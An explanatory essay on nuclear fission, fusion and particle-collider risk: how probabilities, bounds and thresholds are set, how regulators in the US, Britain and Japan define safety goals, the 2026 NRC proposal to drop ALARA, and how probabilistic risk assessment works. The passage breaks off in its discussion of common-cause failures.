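# Does public acceptance of nuclear fission, fusion and particle colliders rest on accurate risk estimates?

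## What does it mean for the acceptance of a risk to be accurate?

The worst conceivable accidents at fission reactors, fusion machines and particle colliders would be rare and severe. Hardly anyone can judge the danger from experience, so governments, regulators and voters rely on calculated probabilities when they decide whether to build and run these machines. The decision to accept a risk cannot be accurate in the same sense as a probability, because it also depends on what people want from the machine and what they are willing to put up with in return.

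### The machines and the accidents people fear

A fission reactor splits uranium nuclei and turns the heat into electricity. PBS NewsHour's *More countries are turning to nuclear power* (2026) reports that over 400 reactors run in 31 countries and supply about a tenth of the world's electricity. The fragments of the split nuclei are radioactive and keep giving off heat after operators stop the chain reaction. If cooling fails, the fuel overheats and can melt, which engineers call core damage.

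Damage to a reactor's core does not necessarily harm anyone outside the plant. In *Nuclear Reactor Risk Assessment*, the risk analyst Brian Johnson distinguishes core damage from the release of radioactive material, which also requires the containment to fail. He distinguishes both from the dose people receive, which depends on the weather and on how the material travels. At Chernobyl in 1986, the core was damaged, radioactive material escaped, and people outside the plant were exposed to it.

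A fusion machine joins light nuclei, in most designs deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Tritium is radioactive and escapes easily. The reaction also releases neutrons, which make the surrounding structure radioactive, and the hot fuel wears some of that structure into dust. The accident designers worry about is a breach that lets tritium and radioactive dust out of the building.

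Particle colliders smash beams of particles together to study what matter consists of. Some people have worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in the United States, or the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, could destroy the Earth by creating a microscopic black hole that grows, or a strangelet, a speck of exotic matter that converts ordinary matter it touches into more of itself. Such an accident is hypothetical, and nobody has observed either object.

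### Estimates, bounds, thresholds, perception and acceptance

Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, defined risk in *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992) as "the chance that something adverse will happen", and insisted on keeping the probability, the event and the severity of its consequences separate. In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (1981), Kaplan and Garrick had already proposed a similar definition of risk as a set of triplets, each made up of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequences.

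A *risk estimate* is a stated probability of a harmful event together with the size of the harm. Engineers often multiply the two, which is convenient but loses information. One death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years give the same product, but few people would regard them as the same risk.

A *risk bound* is an upper limit on a probability, and the true value may be far lower, or zero. It is easy to mistake a bound for an estimate. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* describes a bound from the 1960s, when the US Atomic Energy Commission hired Planning Research Corporation to work out how likely a major reactor accident was. From very limited operating data, the firm concluded that one was no more likely than once in 500 years of operation. Anyone who took that as an estimate would expect two major accidents a year in a fleet of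 1,000 reactors. But a limit drawn from so little data would be loose however safe the reactors were. Another calculation from the same period, based on judgement, failure data and system diagrams, gave probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶, as much as thirteen powers of ten lower.

A *threshold* is the level at which someone has decided that a risk is too high, or low enough to leave alone. Regulators usually set thresholds by comparing them with risks that people already run, such as road accidents. People can argue that a threshold is reasonable, but no experiment can show that it is true.

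*Risk perception*, or how large or worrying people judge a risk to be, only loosely follows the calculated risk. The Health and Safety Executive noted a suggestion that people tolerate the idea of sudden death from electricity at home, which killed about 40 people a year in Britain, more readily than an insidious hazard such as poisoning. This is partly because people's judgments depend on how much they dread a hazard and whether they know it from experience.

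*Risk acceptance* is the decision, by a public, a regulator or an operator, to go ahead. It depends on more than how people perceive the risk. The regulator gave the example of childbirth, which then carried a risk of death of the order of 1 in 10,000. A woman who wants a child will not change her mind on hearing that figure. People who get nothing from a risk can also refuse it, even if they believe it is tiny. The regulator also distinguished *tolerating* a risk from *accepting* it. Tolerating a risk means living with it for the sake of some benefit while expecting someone to keep it under review and reduce it, whereas accepting it means taking it more or less as it stands. Much of what is called public acceptance of nuclear power is probably toleration.

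### How acceptance can go wrong

Suppose a company wants to build a reactor in a town. Its engineers calculate that an accident killing about 100 townspeople would happen once in 100,000 years. The national limit for such an accident is once in 10,000 years. The town votes to allow the reactor.

Suppose the estimate is wrong because the engineers treated two emergency pumps as independent, although both run off the same electrical supply. The real frequency is once in 2,000 years, which is five times the limit, and nobody in the town knows it.

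Suppose instead that the engineers are right but the limit is wrong. The regulator set it when the country had two reactors and never revised it, and the country has since built 200. If every reactor ran exactly at the limit, an accident would kill 100 people somewhere in the country about every 50 years. Nobody asked the public whether it would accept that, and testing pumps would not reveal the problem.

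The estimate and the limit may also both be sound while the residents vote on a mistaken idea of the risk. Some supporters take "safe" to mean that an accident is impossible. Some opponents imagine a power reactor exploding like an atomic bomb, which can't happen because, as the Health and Safety Executive explained, the sudden heating would scatter the fuel and stop the reaction before it built up.

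These faults can also cancel out. A town that rejects a nuclear plant because it mistakenly fears a bomb-like explosion may, by luck, have rejected one with badly wired pumps. So a vote or an opinion poll is poor evidence of whether anyone's risk estimates were right. Engineering and accident records are evidence about the estimate, and surveys are evidence about how people perceive the risk. Setting the threshold for accepting it requires an argument about what people owe each other. The British regulator wrote that whether a risk is tolerable is not a matter for experts alone but for the people who bear it, who are entitled to the best technical advice available.

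### Individual risk, societal risk and the F-N curve

Anyone who states a probability of death also has to state whose death. The Health and Safety Executive pointed out that it would be meaningless to say the average Briton has a 1 in 20 million chance of dying while hang-gliding, because what matters is the risk to people who hang-glide. *Individual risk* is the yearly chance that one exposed person dies, for instance somebody who lives within half a mile of a plant. *Societal risk* is the chance of an accident that kills many people at once.

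The risk to each person can be small even where an accident could harm many people at once. A supermarket near a chemical works, for example, might be at a spot where a permanent resident would face a risk of 1 in 100,000 a year. Each shopper is there for only an hour or so a week, so their individual risk is very small. But the shop is full all day, and an explosion at the works during opening hours would be a disaster. A rule that considered only individual risk would allow the supermarket.

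Risk analysts describe societal risk with an *F-N curve*, which plots the frequency F of accidents that kill N *or more* people. An invented plant with accidents of three sizes gives the idea:

| Deaths (N) | Accidents of this size | Accidents killing N or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100 years | 1 in 91 years |
| 100 | 1 in 1,000 years | 1 in 990 years |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 100,000 years |

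The last column is the F-N curve. It can never rise from left to right, because every accident that kills at least 1,000 people also kills at least 100. The plant's average toll is 0.21 deaths a year, but nearly all of that comes from the two smaller kinds of accident, so the average barely reflects the largest kind, which people are likely to fear most. Analysts can also draw such a curve from past accidents. Around 1992, for example, chemical accidents that killed 100 or more people happened about once every four years worldwide.

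A regulator can then draw a limit on the same graph and require the plant's curve to stay below it. The slope of that limit is a value judgement. *Safety Goals and Risk Metrics in Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (Gordon, Dang and Roewekamp, 2026) gives the Dutch rule for nuclear plants, under which the permitted yearly frequency is 10⁻³ divided by the square of the number of deaths. That allows an accident with 100 deaths once in 10 million years and one with 1,000 deaths once in a billion, so an accident with ten times the deaths must be a hundred times rarer. A British committee on the transport of dangerous substances chose a gentler slope, on which such an accident need only be ten times rarer, and made no extra allowance for people's aversion to large accidents.

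For nuclear accidents, N is hard to determine. Most of the deaths would be from cancers that appear years later, among a much larger number of cancers with other causes, so analysts have to calculate them rather than count them. The Dutch line covers only deaths from the direct effects of high doses, so an accident that caused 1,000 late cancers and no early deaths would not count toward it. The Dutch limit on individual risk does include later cancers.

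### One reactor and the whole fleet

The same figure can seem negligible or alarming depending on how many machines it applies to. Reactor risk is usually given as a core damage frequency, the expected number of core damage accidents per reactor-year (one reactor operating for one year). Several countries, including the United States and Japan, have set an objective of no more than one such accident per 10,000 reactor-years.

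For somebody who lives beside one reactor for 60 years, that comes to a 0.6 per cent chance of core damage next door in all that time. For the world the sum is different. On 17 January 2026 the IAEA (2026), the international nuclear agency, listed 415 reactors in operation and another 23 in suspended operation, 438 altogether. If each had a core damage frequency of exactly 1 in 10,000:

438 reactors × 1/10,000 per year ≈ 0.044 accidents per year, or one about every 23 years.

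Twenty-three years is an average, so the actual gaps between accidents would vary. If the accidents were independent, the chance of at least one in any given decade would be about 35 per cent. Independence is doubtful for reactors that share a site, since one earthquake or flood can reach all of them.

The expected frequency of accidents depends heavily on the starting estimate. Johnson puts the typical estimate of core damage for American reactors nearer 1 in 100,000 a year, and a whole fleet at that level would have one core damage accident in roughly 230 years. He puts a large early release at about 1 in a million, or one in some 2,300 years for the fleet. Someone who accepts nuclear power expecting a serious accident once in two thousand years has accepted a very different risk from someone who expects one every generation, though both may have heard the same phrase, "extremely unlikely".

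### Calibration

A direct way to test a forecaster's probabilities is to collect all the occasions on which they gave a 30 per cent chance and see whether the event happened on 30 per cent of them. If the stated probability matches the frequency at every level, the forecaster is well *calibrated*.

Weather forecasts suit the test well. Bickel, Floehr and Kim (2011), in *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers*, compared 12.8 million forecasts of the chance of rain or snow, made over two years for 734 places in the United States, with weather station records. When The Weather Channel gave a 70 per cent chance, it rained or snowed 84 per cent of the time. The National Weather Service's three-day forecasts for the warmer half of the year averaged about 16 per cent, but rain came about 22 per cent of the time. Because Bickel and colleagues could measure the errors, they could also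 suggest corrections, such as adding five percentage points to forecasts in the middle of the range.

A risk estimate can be well calibrated and still not help with a particular decision. A forecaster who gives the long-run average chance of rain every day will be well calibrated but no help to anyone choosing a day for a picnic. Similarly, a correct average risk for all the world's reactors would not identify the dangerous ones.

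Reactors have not run long enough for the standard statistical test of forecasts to check a very low accident probability. Bickel and colleagues ignored any stated probability that a forecaster had used fewer than 40 times, because their method needs N × p × (1 − p) to exceed about 10, where N is the number of forecasts and p the probability. If p is 1 in 10,000, that requires around 100,000 reactor-years. The World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today* gives the industry's total experience as about 20,000. At the present size of the fleet, the other 80,000 would take some 180 years, during which engineers would keep altering the reactors and so changing the probabilities being tested. Other statistical methods can produce estimates from a handful of accidents, but with wide margins of error.

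Norman Rasmussen, who led the first full calculation of reactor risk in the United States, thought that the true chance of a core melt might be as high as 1 in 2,000 reactor-years. In *Science and Its Limits*, the physicist Alvin Weinberg reckoned that 1,500 reactor-years without a melt gave only about 50 per cent confidence that this upper limit was not too optimistic. Confidence was this low because, even at a rate of 1 in 2,000, there would have been a 47 per cent chance of no melt in that time. Weinberg did not count the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, as a melt, but engineers who later got into the reactor found that about half of the fuel had melted.

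Collider risk estimates cannot be checked against outcomes, even in principle. Anyone left to check would have seen only harmless runs, whether the chance of disaster per run was one in a billion or zero. Physicists can only argue for an upper bound on the risk. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), they have published no figure for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, though the physicist Michelangelo Mangano mentioned probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that such a number is the probability of disaster *if the argument behind it is sound*, and the chance that an argument contains a mistake is much larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

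## How do regulators decide how safe is safe enough?

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer and a dean at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the best-known argument for basing thresholds on the risks that people already run. He thought that society arrives by trial and error at a rough balance between a technology's benefits and the number of people it kills, and that an analyst could estimate this balance from accident statistics. A new technology such as nuclear power would be safe enough if its benefits and expected deaths fitted the same balance.

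### Reading accepted risk off the record

Starr measured risk as deaths per hour of exposure and benefit in dollars per person per year, and plotted one against the other for activities ranging from skiing to commercial aviation. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) lists three regularities that Starr drew from his graphs. The public seemed willing to accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones. People seemed to use the risk of dying from disease as a yardstick for other risks. The risk that people would accept seemed to rise with the third power of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

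Otway and Cohen reanalyzed Starr's data. Starr had derived his third-power law partly by comparing miners' wages with accident rates, but miners would earn something even in a perfectly safe mine. Otway and Cohen therefore subtracted $2.00 an hour, which they took as the basic rate for coal mining in 1967. The remaining pay for danger rose roughly in a straight line with the accident rate.

Subtracting the base wage from total pay can change the apparent relationship between pay and risk. In a hypothetical example, one mine pays $3 an hour and another pays $4, with a base wage of $2 at both. If risk rises with the cube of the whole wage, the second mine should be 2.4 times as risky as the first. If risk is proportional to the extra pay for danger, which is $1 at the first mine and $2 at the second, the second should be twice as risky. Rough accident data can hardly distinguish these predictions.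 Larger coal mines also tended to pay more than small ones despite having fewer accidents, so wages depended on other things besides danger.

Starr's factor of 1,000 between voluntary and involuntary risks did not hold up either. His line for involuntary risks rested on four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. He had assigned natural hazards no benefit, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped that point and fitted a curve to the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit. For voluntary activities, the best fit was a power of 1.8. On these fits, the ratio between voluntary and involuntary risks is not constant. It shrinks by a factor of about 18 with every doubling of the benefit, and the curves eventually cross.

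Starr's figures for benefit were also uncertain. He put the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen pointed out that the whole output of the electricity, gas and sanitary industries was only about $100 per person. Neither figure is obviously right. But if acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the gap Starr thought he had found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

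Otway and Cohen didn't offer their own exponents as improvements, because three points are too few to fit a reliable curve. They also noted that Starr had hedged his results and that people who cited him often left out the hedges. Their criticism discredits Starr's figure of 1,000, but not the general idea that people accept more danger when they choose it.

Their other, more fundamental objection is that accident records show what happened to people, who may have misjudged the danger or had no better option. Car travel became much more common as driving became safer, and Starr took this as a sign of what risk people would accept. But over the same decades Americans' inflation-adjusted disposable income rose about fourfold, and many more of them could afford a car. A miner who takes a dangerous job because there is no other work nearby is also recorded as having accepted the risk.

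### Asking people whether they accept it

In 1978 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues tested Starr's idea by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge the risks and benefits of 30 activities and technologies. The participants also judged what level of risk would be acceptable for each, which could be higher or lower than the present level.

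The participants generally thought that current risks were too high, and there was little systematic relation between the risks and benefits they perceived. Greater benefit went with greater risk only after the researchers adjusted each risk to the level that the participants called acceptable. The participants therefore agreed with Starr about how risk ought to relate to benefit, but disagreed that society had already struck that balance.

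Participants also rated each item on nine characteristics, such as whether people ran the risk voluntarily. The nine could be reduced to two underlying dimensions, which helped to predict how much risk participants would accept for a given benefit, something neither deaths nor dollars alone could have predicted.

The study's 76 participants all belonged to one civic organisation, so they were not a representative sample of the American public. They also didn't have to give anything up to call a risk too high. Someone who thinks cars are far too dangerous may still oppose the speed limits that would make them safer. But the study seriously challenges the argument that living with a risk means accepting it, because the participants lived with these risks and, when asked, said they didn't accept them.

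### The American safety goals

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, adopted its safety goals in 1986 after publishing drafts for comment and trying the goals out for two years. It began with two qualitative aims. Nobody living near a reactor should bear a significant additional risk to life and health, and the risk to society should be no greater than that of other practicable ways of generating electricity.

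To turn "significant" into a number, the commissioners chose 0.1 per cent. A reactor should add no more than a thousandth to the risk of death that its neighbours already face, and the NRC applied this separately to sudden deaths and to cancer:

- Accidents of all kinds killed about 5 in every 10,000 Americans a year. A thousandth of that is 5 in 10 million, which became the goal for prompt deaths from reactor accidents.
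- Cancer killed about 2 in every 1,000 Americans a year. A thousandth of that is 2 in a million, which became the goal for cancer deaths caused by the plant.

The first goal applies to the average person within a mile of the plant and the second to the average person within ten miles. In a town of 10,000 people near a reactor, about 20 would die of cancer every year even without the reactor. The second goal allows one more cancer death every 50 years, an increase too small to detect.

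To check whether a plant meets these goals, analysts must trace each possible accident from the core to the radiation dose that neighbours receive. This is laborious, so the NRC's staff later adopted two simpler targets as stand-ins. These are a core damage frequency of 1 in 10,000 reactor-years and a large early release frequency of 1 in 100,000 reactor-years, where "early" means before neighbours have had time to evacuate.

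Multiplying how often an accident happens by the chance that it kills a given person shows when the simple targets are good enough stand-ins for the goals. If a large early release happens once in 100,000 years, the goal of 5 in 10 million is met as long as the average person within a mile has no more than a 5 per cent chance of dying promptly in such a release. If core damage happens once in 10,000 years, the cancer goal is met as long as the average person within ten miles has no more than a 2 per cent chance of dying of cancer as a result. Those percentages depend on the plant, the weather and the evacuation, so a reactor that meets the simple targets meets the goals only if the assumptions about them are right.

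The choice of 0.1 per cent, rather than 1 or 0.01, is a judgement about what counts as too small to matter and does not follow from the accident statistics. Oddly, the same rule would also allow a country with deadlier roads to run more dangerous reactors. If Fischhoff's participants were right that existing risks were too high, then the goals use a benchmark that is itself too high, though taking only a thousandth of it leaves a wide margin.

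The goals also have the same weakness as the invented town's limit, because they don't depend on how many reactors a country builds. They are aims for the NRC's regulations as a whole, so a plant does not break the law just by missing one.

### The British limits

Britain set its figures after a public inquiry into Sizewell B, a proposed nuclear power station in Suffolk. Sir Frank Layfield, who ran the inquiry, complained that people had too little information to understand how the government regulated nuclear safety. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk", and recommended that the Health and Safety Executive publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk.

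The scheme that followed has an upper limit, a lower level, and a wide band between them. Above the limit the regulator refuses the risk whatever the benefits. Below the lower level it normally asks for nothing more. In between, the operator must reduce the risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The regulator placed these levels by comparing them with familiar risks:

| Yearly risk of death | A comparable risk in Britain | What the level means |
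|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | Work in the riskier jobs within industries such as mining | Limit for workers |
| 1 in 10,000 | Traffic accidents | Limit for the public near any large industrial plant |
| 1 in 100,000 | Accidents at work in the very safest industries | Limit for the public near a new nuclear plant |
| 1 in 1 million | A gas fire or explosion at home | Broadly acceptable |

The Health and Safety Executive used a method close to Starr's. It looked at the risks that people take for some personal benefit, such as pay, and the risks they usually ignore, and set its limits at the same levels. It also shared his view that people want much more protection from risks that others impose on them, but it allowed for a far smaller difference than his factor of 1,000. Its limit is ten times stricter for a member of the public than for a worker, and a hundred times stricter for the neighbour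 of a new nuclear plant.

The upper limit for the public, an added 1 in 10,000 chance of death a year, raises a young man's risk proportionally more than an older man's. A British man of 20 had about a 1 in 1,100 chance of dying within a year, so the limit would add about a ninth to his risk. A man of 60 had a 1 in 65 chance, so it would add less than 1 per cent. The regulator also pointed out that its comparisons somewhat overstate the relative harm of radiation, because its tables count an immediate death in a car crash the same as a death from radiation, which mostly shortens lives through cancers that come years later.

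In practice, most of the argument is about the middle band. Suppose an operator could add an emergency pump for £3 million, and engineers estimate that it would prevent half a death on average over the life of the plant. If the government values preventing a death at £2 million, the pump's benefit is worth £1 million, so it would fail an ordinary cost-benefit test. British courts have been stricter since a coal-mining case in 1949. The operator can refuse to add the pump only if the cost is *grossly* out of proportion to the benefit, and three to one may not be gross, especially if the risk is near the upper limit. ALARP therefore favours safety, but nobody has fixed the ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate.

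The Health and Safety Executive admitted that many experts had thought the subject too difficult for ordinary people, or had feared that discussing it would provoke objections to things that didn't really bother anyone. It published the first version of its document in February 1988, invited comments, and printed all of them that November. A second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point in Somerset, then examined the figures, and a revised version appeared in 1992. This was unusually open for the time, but the working group consisted of officials, scientists, engineers and the chairman of an industrial gas company. The public could object to the numbers only after these specialists had chosen them, whereas Layfield thought public opinion should underlie them.

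More recent critics have complained that ALARP demands too much. In 2025 the British government asked a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton to review nuclear regulation. In November it reported that the system too often pushed operators to spend out of proportion to the risk, and it called for clearer limits on what ALARP requires. The government promised to act on the taskforce's recommendations. New guidance could change the point at which inspectors tell an operator it has done enough, but guidance alone can't remove the duty to reduce risk so far as is reasonably practicable, which comes from a 1974 Act of Parliament.

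### Japan, and the towns that a count of deaths leaves out

Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission proposed goals in 2003 that resemble the American ones, though it set the figures directly rather than as a fraction of other risks. For people near a plant, the average yearly risk of prompt death from an accident should not exceed about 1 in a million, and the same limit applies to death from a later cancer. In 2006 the commission added targets of one core damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years and one failure of the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, per 100,000 reactor-years. The goals were still officially interim in March 2011, when a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and three of its reactors melted down.

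The Fukushima accident exposed a gap in safety goals that count only deaths. More than 100,000 people left their homes and whole towns stood empty for years, but radiation caused no prompt deaths. Evacuation helps a plant meet such a goal, because people who have left don't receive the dose. A reactor that forced a town to evacuate every ten years could still meet the goal, as long as everyone got out in time.

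The subsidiary targets give some protection against this. A reactor that has core damage once in 10,000 years can't force a town to evacuate once a decade, whatever the death toll would have been. But a core damage target doesn't distinguish between a melted core inside an intact building and one that contaminates a province.

In 2013 Japan's new regulator, the Nuclear Regulation Authority, added a target that deals with contamination directly. Accidents that release more than 100 terabecquerels of caesium-137 should happen no more than once in a million reactor-years, not counting deliberate attacks. Caesium-137 takes about 30 years to lose half its radioactivity and is the main reason contaminated land stays empty. The Fukushima accident released very roughly a hundred times the threshold amount.

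One argument for leaving relocation out of the safety goals is that the number of people who have to move depends partly on the dose at which a government orders them to leave, so a relocation target would measure that policy as well as the reactor. The NRC does count property damage when it weighs the cost of a new safety requirement against the benefit. But losing a town is a large part of what people fear from a reactor accident, and someone who hears that a plant meets its safety goal could easily assume that the goal covers that loss. A limit on released caesium avoids most of the problem with a relocation target, because the amount released doesn't depend on who is told to leave.

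### The American proposal to drop ALARA

Besides setting goals for accidents, regulators limit the small radiation doses that workers and neighbours receive when reactors, hospitals and laboratories operate normally. The NRC caps these at 50 millisieverts (mSv) a year for a worker and 1 mSv for a member of the public. The millisievert is a unit of dose weighted for its effect on health, and a chest X-ray gives about 0.1 mSv. The NRC set the worker cap in 1991 using the same kind of comparison as the British limits, so that a worker's risk of dying from a cancer caused by the job would roughly match the risk of death in industries without radiation.

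American rules also require doses to be kept "as low as is reasonably achievable" (ALARA) below the cap. This requirement is based on the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose and that no dose is safe. Under that assumption, a worker just under the cap still runs a risk, which is worth reducing if the reduction is cheap.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider both the model and ALARA, as part of a plan to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. He also told the agency to consider "determinate" limits, under which a plant that stayed below the limit would have to do little more to reduce radiation doses.

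In July 2026 the NRC published a proposed rule, *Reforming and Modernizing the NRC's Radiation Protection Framework*. The agency decided against determinate limits for cancer because they require a dose below which radiation does no harm, and it found no scientific consensus that such a dose exists. According to a 2020 analysis it cited, any threshold would be no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. The agency therefore kept the linear model, but it proposed removing the rule based on that model.

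The NRC's case against ALARA is about how people apply the rule. It argued that the word "reasonably" had gradually lost its force, until plants and inspectors expected any available reduction in dose, however small or expensive. Some plants spent far more to avert a dose than the agency thought the reduction was worth. The agency also said that a vague standard invites inconsistent enforcement. It proposed replacing ALARA with a "graded approach", a series of fixed dose levels at which a plant has to take progressively stronger precautions.

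The NRC had already heard much of this in 2015, when it received three petitions to abandon the linear model and ALARA on the ground that low doses are good for people. It denied them in 2021, explaining that ALARA required only reasonable measures, not the lowest possible dose. It now says that this description is still correct but that practice has departed from it. So the new proposal does not rest on a discovery that low doses are harmless.

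The worst-case worry is that doses will rise towards the limits. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, told reporters that the agency was "just removing the ambiguity" (McDermott, 2026, *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, Associated Press). The agency expects doses to stay far below the limits, partly because working in areas of high radiation is slow and expensive, and the industry's trade association agrees. Justin Friedman, a nuclear energy consultant, called ALARA a "moving target" for regulation.

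Kathryn Higley, who heads the National Council on Radiation Protection and Measurements, gave McDermott an example of ALARA doing harm. A worker who puts on a respirator and full protective clothing to avoid a small dose moves more slowly and may suffer heat stress, which could be worse than the radiation. But she also objected to removing ALARA while leaving the annual cap for workers at 50 mSv. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, whose advice most countries follow, recommends a limit averaging 20 mSv a year.

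Her objection seems the strongest. The NRC once decided that it need not match the international limit because workers were already receiving less than that. If ALARA is part of the reason, the agency can't drop ALARA and keep using the low doses to justify its higher limit. Under the linear model, which the agency has kept, a worker who receives 50 mSv a year has two and a half times the added cancer risk of one who receives 20. Whether anyone will actually receive 50 depends on how much of the present margin comes from the rule and how much from the plants' own interest in keeping doses down, which nobody has measured.

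Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, wanted the NRC to improve ALARA instead. He argues that the rule already allows for cost, and that critics are wrong to think it demands the lowest possible dose at any price. Katy Huff, a former US assistant secretary for nuclear energy, had also expected the agency to clarify the word "reasonable", though she said she could be persuaded that the graded approach would work as well. The NRC considered a clarification but concluded that it would not last.

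Although the caps are said to "remain unchanged", workers could exceed the annual limit in some circumstances if their dose over several years stayed within bounds, and plants could apply for higher public limits case by case. The NRC also wants to raise a threshold for radioactive emissions from 0.1 to 0.25 mSv a year, calculated as the dose to a hypothetical person living at the edge of the site. At a public meeting in August, an NRC official insisted that this was a reporting threshold and that plants would still have to monitor their emissions "down to zero", according to Nuclear News' *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026).

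The NRC expects removing ALARA, which it says stifles innovation, to save the whole industry about $9.5 million a year. Even if all of that went to the 94 American power reactors, each would save only about $100,000. The estimate leaves out benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and developers of new reactors may gain more than existing plants, which could keep their present programmes. Still, if the saving is near that size, the cost of ALARA is a weak reason for removing it, and the case has to rest on making the rules clearer.

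The public had 45 days to comment. More than 550 people joined the August meeting, some of whom said this was too short for so large a change. An NRC official said at the meeting that more time would jeopardise the schedule set by the president's order. Senator Patty Murray asked for an extension, which Nieh (2026) refused in a letter of 21 August. By comparison, the British regulator took four years to get from its first figures to its revised ones.

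The order's deadline, which NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* gives as 18 months from May 2025, passed on 23 November 2026. In October the agency finished its first major reactor rule under the order, which concerned the use of test data from government demonstration reactors. For the radiation rule, the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), an American think tank that promotes new reactors, listed a final publication date of 31 December 2026 in its July timetable. By September it had moved the date to 17 February 2027. On that schedule, ALARA still binds the NRC's licensees in December 2026, though the Energy Department has already stopped using it.

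## How is the chance of a reactor accident calculated?

To check whether a reactor meets a target of one core damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years, engineers have to estimate how often it would have one. Such accidents are too rare to count at a single reactor, but pumps, valves and generators fail often enough to count. Engineers use those failures to calculate how often several would coincide and let the core melt, a method they call *probabilistic risk assessment*.

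The designers of early reactors didn't calculate the chance of an accident. They imagined a set of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe, assumed that the most important piece of emergency equipment then failed too, and built the plant so that the core would survive. Johnson points out that this method treats frequent and very rare mishaps alike and doesn't quantify the risk. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, describes an early attempt to do so. In 1953 General Electric, which ran the US government's plutonium reactors at Hanford, proposed to calculate the chance of disaster from chains of small malfunctions. It gave up after eight months because its staff couldn't imagine all the paths to failure, and its statisticians and engineers didn't know each other's fields.

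### Following a power cut through the plant

Analysts start with a list of *initiating events*, the disturbances that could begin an accident, such as a burst pipe, a fire or an earthquake. Losing grid power is an important one, because the pumps that cool the core need electricity even after the reactor shuts down. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, a guide by NRC staff (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), gives the example of a plant that loses grid power 0.05 times a year, or once in 20 years on average.

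The analyst then draws an *event tree*, which follows the event forward in time and branches wherever a safety system could work or fail. For illustration, suppose this plant has two diesel generators and a pump, driven by the reactor's own steam, that can cool the core for some hours until its control batteries run down. Both generators fail in 1 power cut out of 2,500, the steam pump fails 1 time in 10, and the grid stays down too long 1 time in 5.

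| Diesel generators | Steam pump | Grid back in time? | Times per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one works | Not needed | Not needed | 0.04998 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Works | Yes | 0.0000144 | Core safe |
| Both fail | Works | No | 0.0000036 | Core damage |
| Both fail | Fails | Too late to help | 0.000002 | Core damage |

Each frequency is the product of the numbers along its branch. The frequency in the third row, for example, is 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 × 0.2. The two rows that end in core damage add up to 5.6 in a million per year, or once in about 180,000 years. In a real assessment, analysts do this for thousands of sequences and add up the results to get the plant's core damage frequency.

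Power cuts that defeat both generators are too rare to count, so the analyst calculates the figure of 1 in 2,500 with a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure and works backwards to its causes. A generator might not start (say 8 times in 1,000), might break down while running (7 in 1,000) or might be away for repair (5 in 1,000). Any one of these puts the generator out of action, so the chances add up to 20 in 1,000, or 1 in 50. To find the chance that both generators fail, the analyst multiplies their individual chances: 1/50 × 1/50 is 1 in 2,500.

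The failure rates are uncertain, so analysts usually give a range for the result. Siu and colleagues describe a plant whose core damage frequency has a 90 per cent chance of lying between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the mean is 2.7 times as high because the few high values pull it up. The NRC compares the mean with its guidelines.

A Level 1 assessment stops at core damage. Level 2 also estimates how often radioactive material then escapes the containment. If a tenth of the core damage accidents in the example broke the containment, radioactive material would escape once in 1.8 million years. Level 3 goes on to estimate doses and deaths. Each level uses the results of the one before, so an error in the pumps' failure rate also affects the estimated number of cancers. Gordon and colleagues report that Level 3 assessments are much less common than the other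 two, though Britain, the Netherlands and South Korea use them. For many reactors, therefore, nobody has directly calculated the risk to people living nearby.

### One cause, many failures

Multiplying the failure rates of a reactor's subsystems can give a very small chance of an accident. The physicist Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, recounts that in 1966 General Electric put the chance of a catastrophic failure at one in a million a year. It reasoned that its reactors had three major subsystems, each of which would fail once in a hundred years, and multiplied 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100.

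That calculation assumes that the failure of one subsystem doesn't make the others more likely to fail. If whatever broke the first always broke the other two, the chance of all three failing would be 1 in 100, which is 10,000 times higher, even though each subsystem's failure rate is the same. Engineers call the failure of several parts from a single cause a *common-cause failure*. The cause can be as ordinary as a mechanic servicing two pumps in the same wrong way.

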